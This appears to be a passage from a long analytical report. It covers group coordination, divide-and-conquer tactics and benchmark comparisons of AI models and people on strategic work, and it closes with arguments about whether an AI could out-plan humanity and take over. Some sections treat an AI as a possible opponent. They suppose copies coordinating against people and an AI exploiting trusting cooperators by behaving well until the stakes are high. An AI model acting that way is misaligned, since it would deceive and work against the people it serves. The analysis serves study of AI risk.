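If each member of a group of four independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which a group has to combine facts held by different members to find the best answer. Groups mentioned far more of their shared information than their unshared information, by about two standard deviations. They were also eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all knew everything.

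Getting everyone to speak up would not fully solve the problem, because people judge new facts in light of the choice they already favour. Two later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still fail if their members exchanged everything relevant. Making someone argue against the favoured choice, known as devil's advocacy, helps. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using it decided better than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

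Warning signs of an attack can be scattered among several organisations. Suppose five electricity companies each notice an odd login, which is three times as likely if somebody is preparing to attack the whole grid. The chance of such an attack was 1 in 100 beforehand, or odds of 1 to 99. One login raises the odds to 3 to 99, a chance of about 3 per cent, and each company reasonably ignores it. If the signs are independent, all five together raise the odds to 243 to 99, a chance of 71 per cent. Reports from companies that noticed nothing would lower the figure, so somebody has to collect those too. An opponent that understands this can spread out its preparations so that nobody sees more than one weak sign.

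In the summer of 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student, and the CIA knew that two al-Qaeda suspects had come to the United States. Nobody put these facts together before the attacks of 11 September. At the time they were scattered among thousands of other reports, and they stand out now partly because everyone knows what followed. The people who held them were also not in the same room, as Stasser and Titus's students were, so better discussion would have helped only after somebody had brought them together.

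### A ruler and two groups

People who recognise an opponent may still not resist it, because some of them may gain from what it does to the others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats keeping a ruler within limits as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler can take from either or both of two groups, and fails only if both resist. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, used these payoffs:

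| What happens | Ruler | Victim | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler takes from nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler takes from one group, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The ruler takes from one group, and only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The ruler takes from one group, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The ruler takes from both groups, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |

If the ruler takes from both groups, each gets 7 by resisting together and 2 by giving in. This is a coordination game, and promises can solve it. If he takes from only one and gives the other a small share, the favoured group gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by helping. A selfish group will do nothing, and the victim then has no reason to resist alone, so neither group is making a mistake by not resisting.

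Weingast's solution depends on the game being repeated. Suppose that a favoured group which stays quiet once can never again expect help, and that the ruler then takes from both groups for ever. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, helping is worthwhile when

7 + 8(δ + δ² + …) ≥ 9 + 2(δ + δ² + …)

This holds whenever δ is at least ¼, so even quite impatient people should help. But the ruler can use repetition too. If a favoured group objects, he can make it his next victim.

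Cason and Mui compared eight versions of the game, with 522 students in all. The students played in threes, with neutral labels instead of words like "ruler" and "victim". In some versions they met new partners every round. In others they stayed together for eight rounds, for 50 rounds, or until the roll of a die ended the game, which took eight rounds on average. In half of the versions, the two subjects could each send the other one private signal before deciding, to show whether they intended to resist. The table gives the results after the first 20 rounds:

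| How long groups stayed together | Ruler took from someone, without signals | Ruler took from someone, with signals | Both resisted an attack on one, without signals | Both resisted an attack on one, with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die ended the game | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

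Repetition alone deterred rulers much less than the theory allows. In the games ended by a die, each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another, so δ was far above ¼. Yet rulers who faced no signals still took from someone in 88 per cent of rounds. They also soon learned to divide their subjects. In the first ten rounds, subjects successfully resisted 69 per cent of attempts to take from both. After that, more than 95 per cent of attacks were on one subject only.

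Fear of becoming the next victim explains part of this. In nine of the eight-round games where the ruler kept taking in most rounds, only the favoured subject resisted at the start. The ruler then targeted her in eight of those nine. When Cason and Mui shuffled the subjects' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance in the eight-round games rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Anonymity is an easy way to protect people who resist, but it fails if the opponent can identify them.

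The signal from the favoured subject mattered most. Subjects resisted successfully between 48 and 70 per cent of the time when both signalled that they would resist, but at most 4 per cent when the favoured one did not. Free conversation works better still. In an experiment in Cason and Mui's *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), it raised successful resistance from 15 to 58 per cent. Victims joined in sooner and argued harder, while favoured subjects more often proposed giving in.

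Cason and Mui (2015) found in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* that putting a committee in each role, instead of an individual, did not make resistance more frequent. Privacy also matters, because in an earlier experiment rulers who could read players' messages used them to choose their victims. A rival that can monitor people's conversations might gain more from them than the people do.

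### Buying members one at a time

An outsider can also break up a group by paying some of its members. Economists have studied this in exclusive contracts, in which a customer promises to buy from only one seller. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed in 1991 how a seller might use these contracts to keep out a better rival, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended the argument in 2000.

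Suppose a town has three bakers and one flour mill. A cheaper mill would save each baker €100 a year, but it will open only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. Without a competitor, the old mill earns an extra €75 a year from each baker, or €225 in all. That is too little to pay all three bakers €100 each to buy only from the old mill, but signing up two is enough to keep the new mill from opening. The old mill can offer those two slightly more than €100 each and still keep almost €25. The third baker gets nothing and goes on paying the old price.

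The old mill can do even better by approaching the bakers in turn. The first baker sees that if she refuses, the old mill can still profitably sign the other two for about €100 each. The new mill will stay away whatever she does, so she may as well sign for a few euros. The second baker knows that if he refuses, the old mill can sign the third, so he signs for a few euros too. Together the bakers lose savings of €300 a year and receive almost nothing.

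All three bakers have reasoned correctly, so better reasoning would not save them, and by the counterfactual test human error accounts for none of the loss. A binding agreement to refuse would save them. Pride might also help a little, because people often reject insultingly small offers even when they lose money by it. If the first baker does so, the mill has to pay about €200 for the other two.

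Buyers in laboratory experiments were harder to divide than the bakers, but sellers could still divide them. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that when a seller had to make every buyer the same offer, talking to each other helped buyers resist and led the seller to offer more. When the seller could treat buyers differently, it responded to their talking with more divide-and-conquer offers, and it shut out its rival more often than under equal offers. Talking therefore protects a group best when nobody can offer its members separate deals. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012) reports that sellers also kept out fewer rivals when the rival could talk to the buyers.

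The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Landeo and Spier report in the 2007 draft of *Naked Exclusion* that secret offers weakened the seller. But in another paper called *Naked Exclusion*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that being able to treat buyers differently helped the seller only when it could approach them one after another and in secret. A buyer approached this way may fear that the others have already signed.

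Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in their reply to Segal and Whinston, stress that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile. They are profitable only under limited conditions, including that the newcomer needs a minimum size. Many joint defences also need a minimum size, like the funds in the threshold games. If a ban on selling computer chips to a rival needs eight of the ten countries it threatens, the rival has to buy off only three to defeat the ban.

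An opponent may also promise a reward it does not intend to give. In August 1939 Germany secured the Soviet Union's neutrality with a pact that secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

### Winning people over

An opponent has less need to divide people who trust it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the language model GPT-5.2, and told them that their partner was an AI. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 37. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

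Students who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. Those who could chat with it for up to three minutes before the first round cooperated in 84 per cent. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 per cent. The students without chat were at a different university, which may explain some of the difference but, given its size, probably not most of it.

Cooperating was sensible, because the AI opened by cooperating in about nine games out of ten or more and rarely betrayed anyone first. The worry is that many people seemed to cooperate unconditionally. Among students who could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40 per cent of those with an AI partner cooperated whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner. They estimated that tit-for-tat best described another 40 per cent of those with human partners, but nobody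 with an AI partner. An AI could exploit unconditional cooperators by behaving well until the stakes were high, as the trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment did. However, the AI betrayed few people, so some who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated if betrayed.

People can also see a machine's goodwill as a chance to profit. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, examined cooperation with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human, in single games and games with a fixed number of rounds. They also recorded people's beliefs and emotions, because people may treat a machine differently even when they expect it to play well. In earlier experiments that Anwar and Georgalos review, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.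 Researchers have since found this pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated human and AI partners alike.

Conversation may explain much of the contrast. People are most clearly reluctant to cooperate with machines in single games without communication, and in a 2018 study even ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and a program. People's wariness of machines would therefore give them some protection against a program that can't communicate, but less against one that can.

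### When a threat unites people

A visible enemy can also make people cooperate more. In 2009 the biologists Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes found that players in a public goods game gave more to their group when it competed with another group. A 2016 review by the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues found that people who had suffered more violence in wars tended to join more community groups afterwards and to behave more cooperatively, especially towards their own side.

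This helps people who face a common opponent, provided they agree on who is on their side. In another experiment, groups whose members could talk among themselves competed more aggressively with other groups, and everyone earned less. If two countries blamed each other for a dangerous AI system, greater unity within each could make matters worse.

The threat also has to be plain to everyone. Britain and the Soviet Union had distrusted each other for more than twenty years, and in the summer of 1939 they failed to agree on an alliance that might have prevented the war. Within three weeks of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, they signed an agreement to fight together. An opponent that wants to keep people from uniting against it has good reason to stay friendly with some of them until it no longer needs to.

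### Whether an AI opponent would be united

An opponent with many members may have trouble cooperating too. But Muehlhauser and Salamon counted easy coordination among copies as one of a machine's advantages. If every copy of an AI system aims for the same outcome, none of them gains by leaving the work to the others, so they face no social dilemma.

Copies might cooperate even if each cared only about its own points. Two exact copies in the same position will make the same choice. In Anwar and Georgalos's game they can therefore expect 30 points each if they cooperate and 17 each if they don't, so they should cooperate. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that equally rational people should reason this way. He invited 20 friends and colleagues to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and 14 of them chose to betray the rest. Each player could suspect that the others would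 think differently, which exact copies have much less reason to do.

The argument weakens once the copies start work. Two copies that have had different conversations are no longer in the same position and may not choose alike. Copies can also have opposing aims, for example if each has to get the best price for a different owner. Even copies with the same aim may know different things, and so have to pool what they know, as people do. They also have the same faults, so a trick that deceives one may deceive them all.

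In a 2025 test, the best language model answered questions about coordinating a coalition better than average human players but much worse than elite ones. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people with questions about positions in a computer wargame, and another model marked the answers out of 100. On the coalition questions, elite players scored 94.2, the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 61.2, and average players scored 43.2. GPT-4.1 was about as far behind the elite players on the other three kinds of question, so it had no special difficulty with coalitions. Newer models have long since replaced it, and the test measured advice about cooperation rather than cooperation between models.

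In an older experiment cited by Anwar and Georgalos, two agents running GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their cooperation varied little with the rewards for cooperating or the likely length of the game, which suggests a general tendency to cooperate rather than a specific tendency to cooperate with copies of themselves.

By 2026, developers were also assigning large teams of AI agents to a single task. A team that succeeds can evidently split up the work and combine the results, but this is weaker evidence about how the agents would behave in a conflict, where an opponent would try to turn them against each other. If people ever had to divide such a team, bribes would work only on agents that wanted something for themselves. If the agents were copies with a single shared goal, giving them conflicting information or cutting the links between them would probably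 work better.

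## AI systems and people compared on strategic work

A team of AI agents that stays united is a dangerous opponent only if its members are good at strategy. Results from laboratory games don't settle whether they are. At Colonel Blotto, for example, the best models of 2025 beat the average person but not the best people. Researchers have since tested models on work closer to real strategy, such as choosing investments, forecasting world events, running a company and planning military operations. The models do much better at some of these tasks than at others, and some of the tasks have no human results for comparison.

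### Picking ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether language models or people could better predict how much money new products would raise. They chose 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to help pay for making a product. All 30 had started after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money in the autumn of 2025, so nobody could look up the results. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each product, its team and its risks but left out its name and the money raised so far.

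About 20 models compared every pair of the 30 projects and predicted which would raise more. The researchers then ranked the projects for each model by how often it had picked them. They gave each of 346 managers three pairs and combined the answers in the same way. They also asked three investors with business-school training and experience in fields such as banking and venture capital to rank all the projects, on camera and without AI tools.

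The main measure was the rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the number of places by which a project's predicted rank differs from its real one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. With 30 projects, a score of 0.74 means that predictions are typically about 6 places out, compared with 9 places for a score of 0.45 and 12 for guessing.

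| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest with the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers did well on this measure, although they ranked the projects poorly overall. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so a few accounted for most of the money, and the managers ranked enough of those near the top. Someone who had to back five projects would have done about as well with the managers' ranking as with the rankings of most of the better models.

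The gap between the best model and the best investor falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063) because the sample of 30 projects is small. The best of 20 models is also more likely to have been lucky than the best of three investors. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since many models beat the best investor and the leading ones did well again on a second set of 26 projects, though no people took part in that test. General ability was not enough to do well, since the Claude models, which score highly on most tests, ranked near the bottom among the models.

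When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best model's ranking with the best investor's, the score fell from the model's 0.74 to 0.67. Larger mixtures of models, people or both also did worse than the best model alone. Only a blend of two strong models did better, scoring 0.77, but that gain is too small to mean much. Averaging helps when forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but a much weaker partner mostly adds errors. The researchers combined rankings that people and models had made separately, so they did not test whether an investor who could question the model would have improved on it.

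Everyone read the same summaries, so the gap comes from judgement, not information, which makes this one of the few studies that come close to the counterfactual test. However, the investors were behind only because they could not use the model. A fund that pays for Gemini gets the same forecasts as any rival that uses it.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments are a harder test for AI systems, because the people in them have long records of accurate forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs one in which its professional forecasters compete with bots that use language models to search for news and estimate probabilities. In the spring of 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

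Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots had said 49 per cent and the professionals 60 per cent, the bots would score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season in which professionals took part:

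| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −0.26 is like forecasting 59.8 per cent when the professionals forecast 60. The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. As with the ventures, adding weaker forecasters made teams worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

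A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

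This evidence is weaker than the tournament's. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human record has not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute also acknowledges the problem.

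Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus calculated that at least 442 of the 527 forecasters in the test had scored worse than that price. None of them, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. A program could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions by copying the price.

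In Metaculus's tournament, by contrast, people and bots answered the same questions in the same weeks. Experienced forecasters have noticed the change as well. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. AI systems then held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first place. (He works with a company that makes one of them.)

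The best AI systems and the best people are now about equally good at forecasting, and both may be close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Most people are not professional forecasters, so an opponent that used such a system would usually predict events better than the people it faced. But it would gain less against a government that employed good forecasters or used a similar system.

### Eight years in the battery business

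A strategy, unlike a forecast, has to keep working as its own effects change the situation. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested how well AI handles this, using a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a fictional battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue at first, and a newer type brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget.

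Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. Sales of the new one can then grow very fast, but only if the player has invested in it for several years without knowing whether this would pay off. A player who ignores the new battery earns good profits but ends up with a weaker company, while one who invests too much in it too early runs out of money. The company also dismisses managers who make a loss three years running or badly misjudge their sales, which ends the simulation early.

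Allen and McDonald scored 34 models on total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new battery. For each result x, they calculated

(x − worst) / (best − worst)

and then averaged the three. They changed the names of the company and its products so that the models could not simply recall published advice on how to win. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 business students between 2018 and 2025.

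Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored higher than the average student. Surprisingly, the newer and generally more capable GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below the student average. Models such as GPT-5 made good profits from the old battery but spent too little on the new one, a mistake that established companies often make.

The instructions did not say whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth, so a model that aimed for profit lost points for pursuing a defensible goal. Allen and McDonald tested whether this explained the low scores by telling the models to concentrate on the new battery. With this hint, GPT-5 did slightly better but still scored lower than the best models had without it. o3-mini did worse, because it spent so much on the new battery that the company fired the model. So part of the models' trouble was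 balancing two aims, whatever the instructions said.

The human comparison is rough. The students were taking a course about this kind of dilemma, which probably helped them, and they played at home with no reward for doing well. Some later students may have used ChatGPT, although their teachers had told them not to. The simulation also has no live rivals, so competition appears only as news reports and falling prices.

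### Five hundred days as chief executive

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave models a longer and harder task, running a software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the game ends if the company runs out of cash. The model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, negotiates with large customers, and can write programs to analyse the company's records. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. A simulated competitor keeps raising the quality that customers expect, partly in response to the company's own improvements.

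Sixteen models played three times each:

| Player | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| The other 13 models | $0.4 million or less | from none to all 3 |

Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Judging each model by its best run also overstates how well unreliable models would do at running a real company, which gets only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both its other runs, so it averaged about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

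The simple rule-based program that beat them all keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and buys computing capacity according to recent use. But the researchers tried many settings for these rules and reported the best, so the program benefited from trial runs that a new manager would not have. Sterman's benchmark for the beer game had the same advantage. The program still finished far below the $2.2 billion that the researchers roughly estimate a perfect player could reach.

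No humans played the game, so the results don't show whether a person would beat the models. The better models predicted their own cash four weeks ahead more accurately and put a larger share of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group of customers. The game became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor, so part of the difficulty comes from facing a rival that responds. That rival follows a simple formula that isn't designed to bankrupt anyone, but a human rival might try to.

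### Clients who cheat

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) included dishonest clients in a similar game. Twelve models each ran a company for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. About a third of the clients offered well-paid contracts, then increased the amount of work once the model had accepted, so that the model would almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty. These clients weren't marked as dishonest, so a model could identify them only by noticing that its contracts with them kept failing. It could see only its last 20 turns, so it had to write this down to remember it.

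Dishonest clients tricked most models repeatedly, and half of them accepted these clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. Failure to spot these clients caused 47 per cent of bankruptcies. Three models still finished with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, while seven ended with less than they started with. Keeping good notes was the best predictor of success.

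The models that went bankrupt in this way meet the definition of being outmanoeuvred that was used for people. The trick, which never changed during the game, was like that of a contractor who bids low and raises the price later. People might fall for it too, but He and colleagues did not test this, because they compared the models with a simple program rather than with human managers. The models date from early 2026 or before, and a better memory would probably help them.

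### Planning a military operation

In September 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools from six companies with military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Both had to propose solutions to problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The staff took about 19 minutes to produce their proposals, and 48 per cent of these were workable and tactically sound. The best AI tool reached 97 per cent, and the tools worked up to 90 per cent faster.

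The conditions favoured the AI tools. The Air Force chose problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under time pressure, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of this material when they had to decide, while the best tools kept all of it. The company that made the best tool had also rewritten the documents and spreadsheets in a form the tool could use easily. Proposing a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

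By the counterfactual test, some of the gap would close if the staff could quickly look up what they had read, and practice would close more of it for familiar problems. An opponent with tools like these would therefore gain most by presenting people with problems they had not practised. The Air Force judged only the proposals themselves, so its judgement is little evidence of how they would work against an enemy who noticed what was happening and changed its plans.

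### Bargaining

Bargaining does involve people who respond. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially designed Bayesian agents, programs that use the rules of probability to update their estimates as they learn more. All played multiplayer trading games under identical conditions.

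The Bayesian agents gained most from trading. They made aggressive offers, which other players often refused. Such offers can still earn more points on average than modest ones. For example, an offer that would bring a player 10 points earns 3 on average if others accept it three times in ten, while a modest offer that would bring 3 points earns only 2.7 on average even if they accept it nine times in ten.

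When people traded with people and language models traded with language models, the two groups gained about the same in total. The models made cautious offers that conceded a lot, and other models usually accepted them. People proposed trades that seemed fair, and were refused more often. The two might not do equally well against each other, because a person who noticed that a model tended to concede might ask for more.

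In both the bargaining games and CEO-Bench, a specialised program did better than general-purpose language models. An opponent may be able to use both, because a language model that writes software can build a specialised program for itself. The better models in CEO-Bench already wrote code to forecast which customers would leave, but they still did not beat the simple rules.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

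Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a different measure, the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

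A model that can do 27 hours of skilled work can clearly carry out parts of a long plan. But a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that it can outplan an opponent for 27 hours. One reason is that checkable work allows for repeated attempts. If a model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

A programmer can test all five and keep one that works. In a contest with five stages that must each succeed the first time, the same model, with a 50 per cent chance at each stage, would win only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Most strategic moves lie between these cases. A company can test an advertisement in one town before using it everywhere, but it cannot easily undo a merger.

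An opponent also changes the task while the model is working on it. A rival may hide a problem or create a new one when somebody starts looking for it, whereas a fault in a program stays the same during the search. Software tasks also usually come with a clear goal, while the battery company's manager had to decide how much profit to give up for growth.

Training may widen the difference. The research group Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward a model for each correct one. It warns that models may not have improved as quickly at work that is harder to check. Results in business or war come late and only once, and luck affects them, so a model can learn much less from them. Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules are fixed and a program can play millions of games. However, METR reports that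 models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between the two kinds of work need not last.

### How quickly the models are improving

Models are furthest ahead of people when someone gives them the relevant information and asks for one judgement or plan, as with the ventures and the airstrikes. They are least reliable when they have to sustain a strategy over hundreds of decisions, balance several aims, and notice that someone is deceiving them. People also find these things difficult. The only human comparison here for such long tasks is the students who played the battery game, which is too little evidence to show that people are generally better at them.

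AI systems have improved very quickly at some of this work. In forecasting, the bots closed nearly all of a 20-point gap in about a year. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 finished its best run with $33,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with $71,000, and Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Three runs per model are too few to measure such jumps precisely, and GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point but lost it. Even so, one version's weak results were a poor guide to how well the next would do.

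In the battery simulation, models that were better at science and programming were worse at running the company, which is the main evidence against steady progress. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and later ones may not have this problem. Nearly all these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they probably understate what an AI system can do now.

No one in these studies tried to defeat a model in a long contest. The people who judged ventures, forecast events and planned airstrikes worked separately from the machines, and the bargainers' results come from their own groups. The studies therefore measure how well each side does the parts of strategic work. They don't show how much a lead in one part, such as choosing investments, would help an opponent that is still weak in another, such as noticing that its clients are cheating.

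## How much better planning is worth in an unpredictable world

If AI systems keep improving at strategic work, they may come to plan much better than people. How much of an advantage this would give them depends on how far better planning can improve results. A perfect noughts and crosses program cannot beat a child who has learned to play correctly, because the game always ends in a draw when neither side makes a mistake. Skill makes far more difference in business, politics and war, but these are also hard to predict, which may limit what even a brilliant strategist could gain.

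### Barak and Edelman's argument

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability tightly limits the advantage of better planning. They accept that machines may one day far surpass people in many fields, but doubt that a machine could take control by out-planning people.

They begin by arguing that what happens in a society depends on the choices of many people who are hard to predict, so small uncertainties grow until the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Greater ability helps a forecaster up to that point but hardly at all beyond it.

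So intelligence should bring larger gains in engineering than in long-range strategy. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company can only really test a ten-year strategy by following it for ten years. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

They also point out that people would have AI systems of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have equally good engineers, so the second firm is ahead only in long-range strategy, where extra intelligence helps least. The chief executive of the first firm can stay in charge by asking her advisers to justify each proposal in terms she can check, such as revenue or market share. She could not check a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by a huge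 tree of moves and replies, but Barak and Edelman think such plans rarely work outside games.

Adam Elkus makes the related argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that a mastermind has to work through other people, who misunderstand instructions, pursue their own interests and lie. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, Vladimir Putin's officials told him what he wanted to hear about how Ukrainians would respond. Elkus adds that people often outwit systems meant to manage them, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they worked together to raise the fares set by software. Foolish behaviour can hinder a manipulator as well as help one, at least when it is too irregular to predict.

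### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the time beyond which forecasts of a system are no better than its long-run average. Suppose that a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by e, that the error doubles every D days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The horizon is then

T = D × log₂(E / e)

Making the first measurement 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by D × log₂ 1,000, or about 10D, where D is the time errors take to double. If errors double daily, that is only about ten more days, and a measurement a million times more accurate adds about twenty. Each extra day of foresight requires twice the accuracy, much as looking each extra move ahead in chess multiplies the number of positions to search.

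Some systems have an even harder limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small errors in a weather forecast grow faster than large ones, because small eddies change faster than big storms. Suppose halving the initial error gains a forecaster four days, halving it again gains two more, then one, and so on. However often she halves it, she will never gain more than eight days in total. Lorenz put the limit for weather forecasts at a little over two weeks.

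The argument depends heavily on D, and nobody has measured it for politics or business. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in predicting the planets' orbits grow slowly. If errors in forecasting an industry doubled once a year, a measurement 1,000 times better would extend the forecast by ten years, which is long enough to carry out many strategies.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected the best evidence on how far ahead people can predict events. From the 1980s he gathered about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Overall, they did little better than chance, and their accuracy fell towards chance as the forecasts approached about five years ahead. In later tournaments, where questions mostly closed within a year, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. In 2023 Tetlock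 and three colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

So there is a limit to how far ahead people can forecast, but it varies by subject, and skill can triple how far ahead they forecast with the same accuracy. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice to work on questions of middling difficulty, where effort makes the most difference. One reader, commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, accepts that extra intelligence helps most at middle distances, since everyone can predict the very near future and nobody can predict the very distant one. But the reader doubts that people have reached the limit in between. If they haven't, a much better forecaster could gain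 most from questions that seem impossible to forecast today.

### The test scores of chief executives

Barak and Edelman support their second premise with results from tests the Swedish army gave young men. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average, higher than about 80 per cent of the population. Members of parliament had scored 0.7 above the average, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

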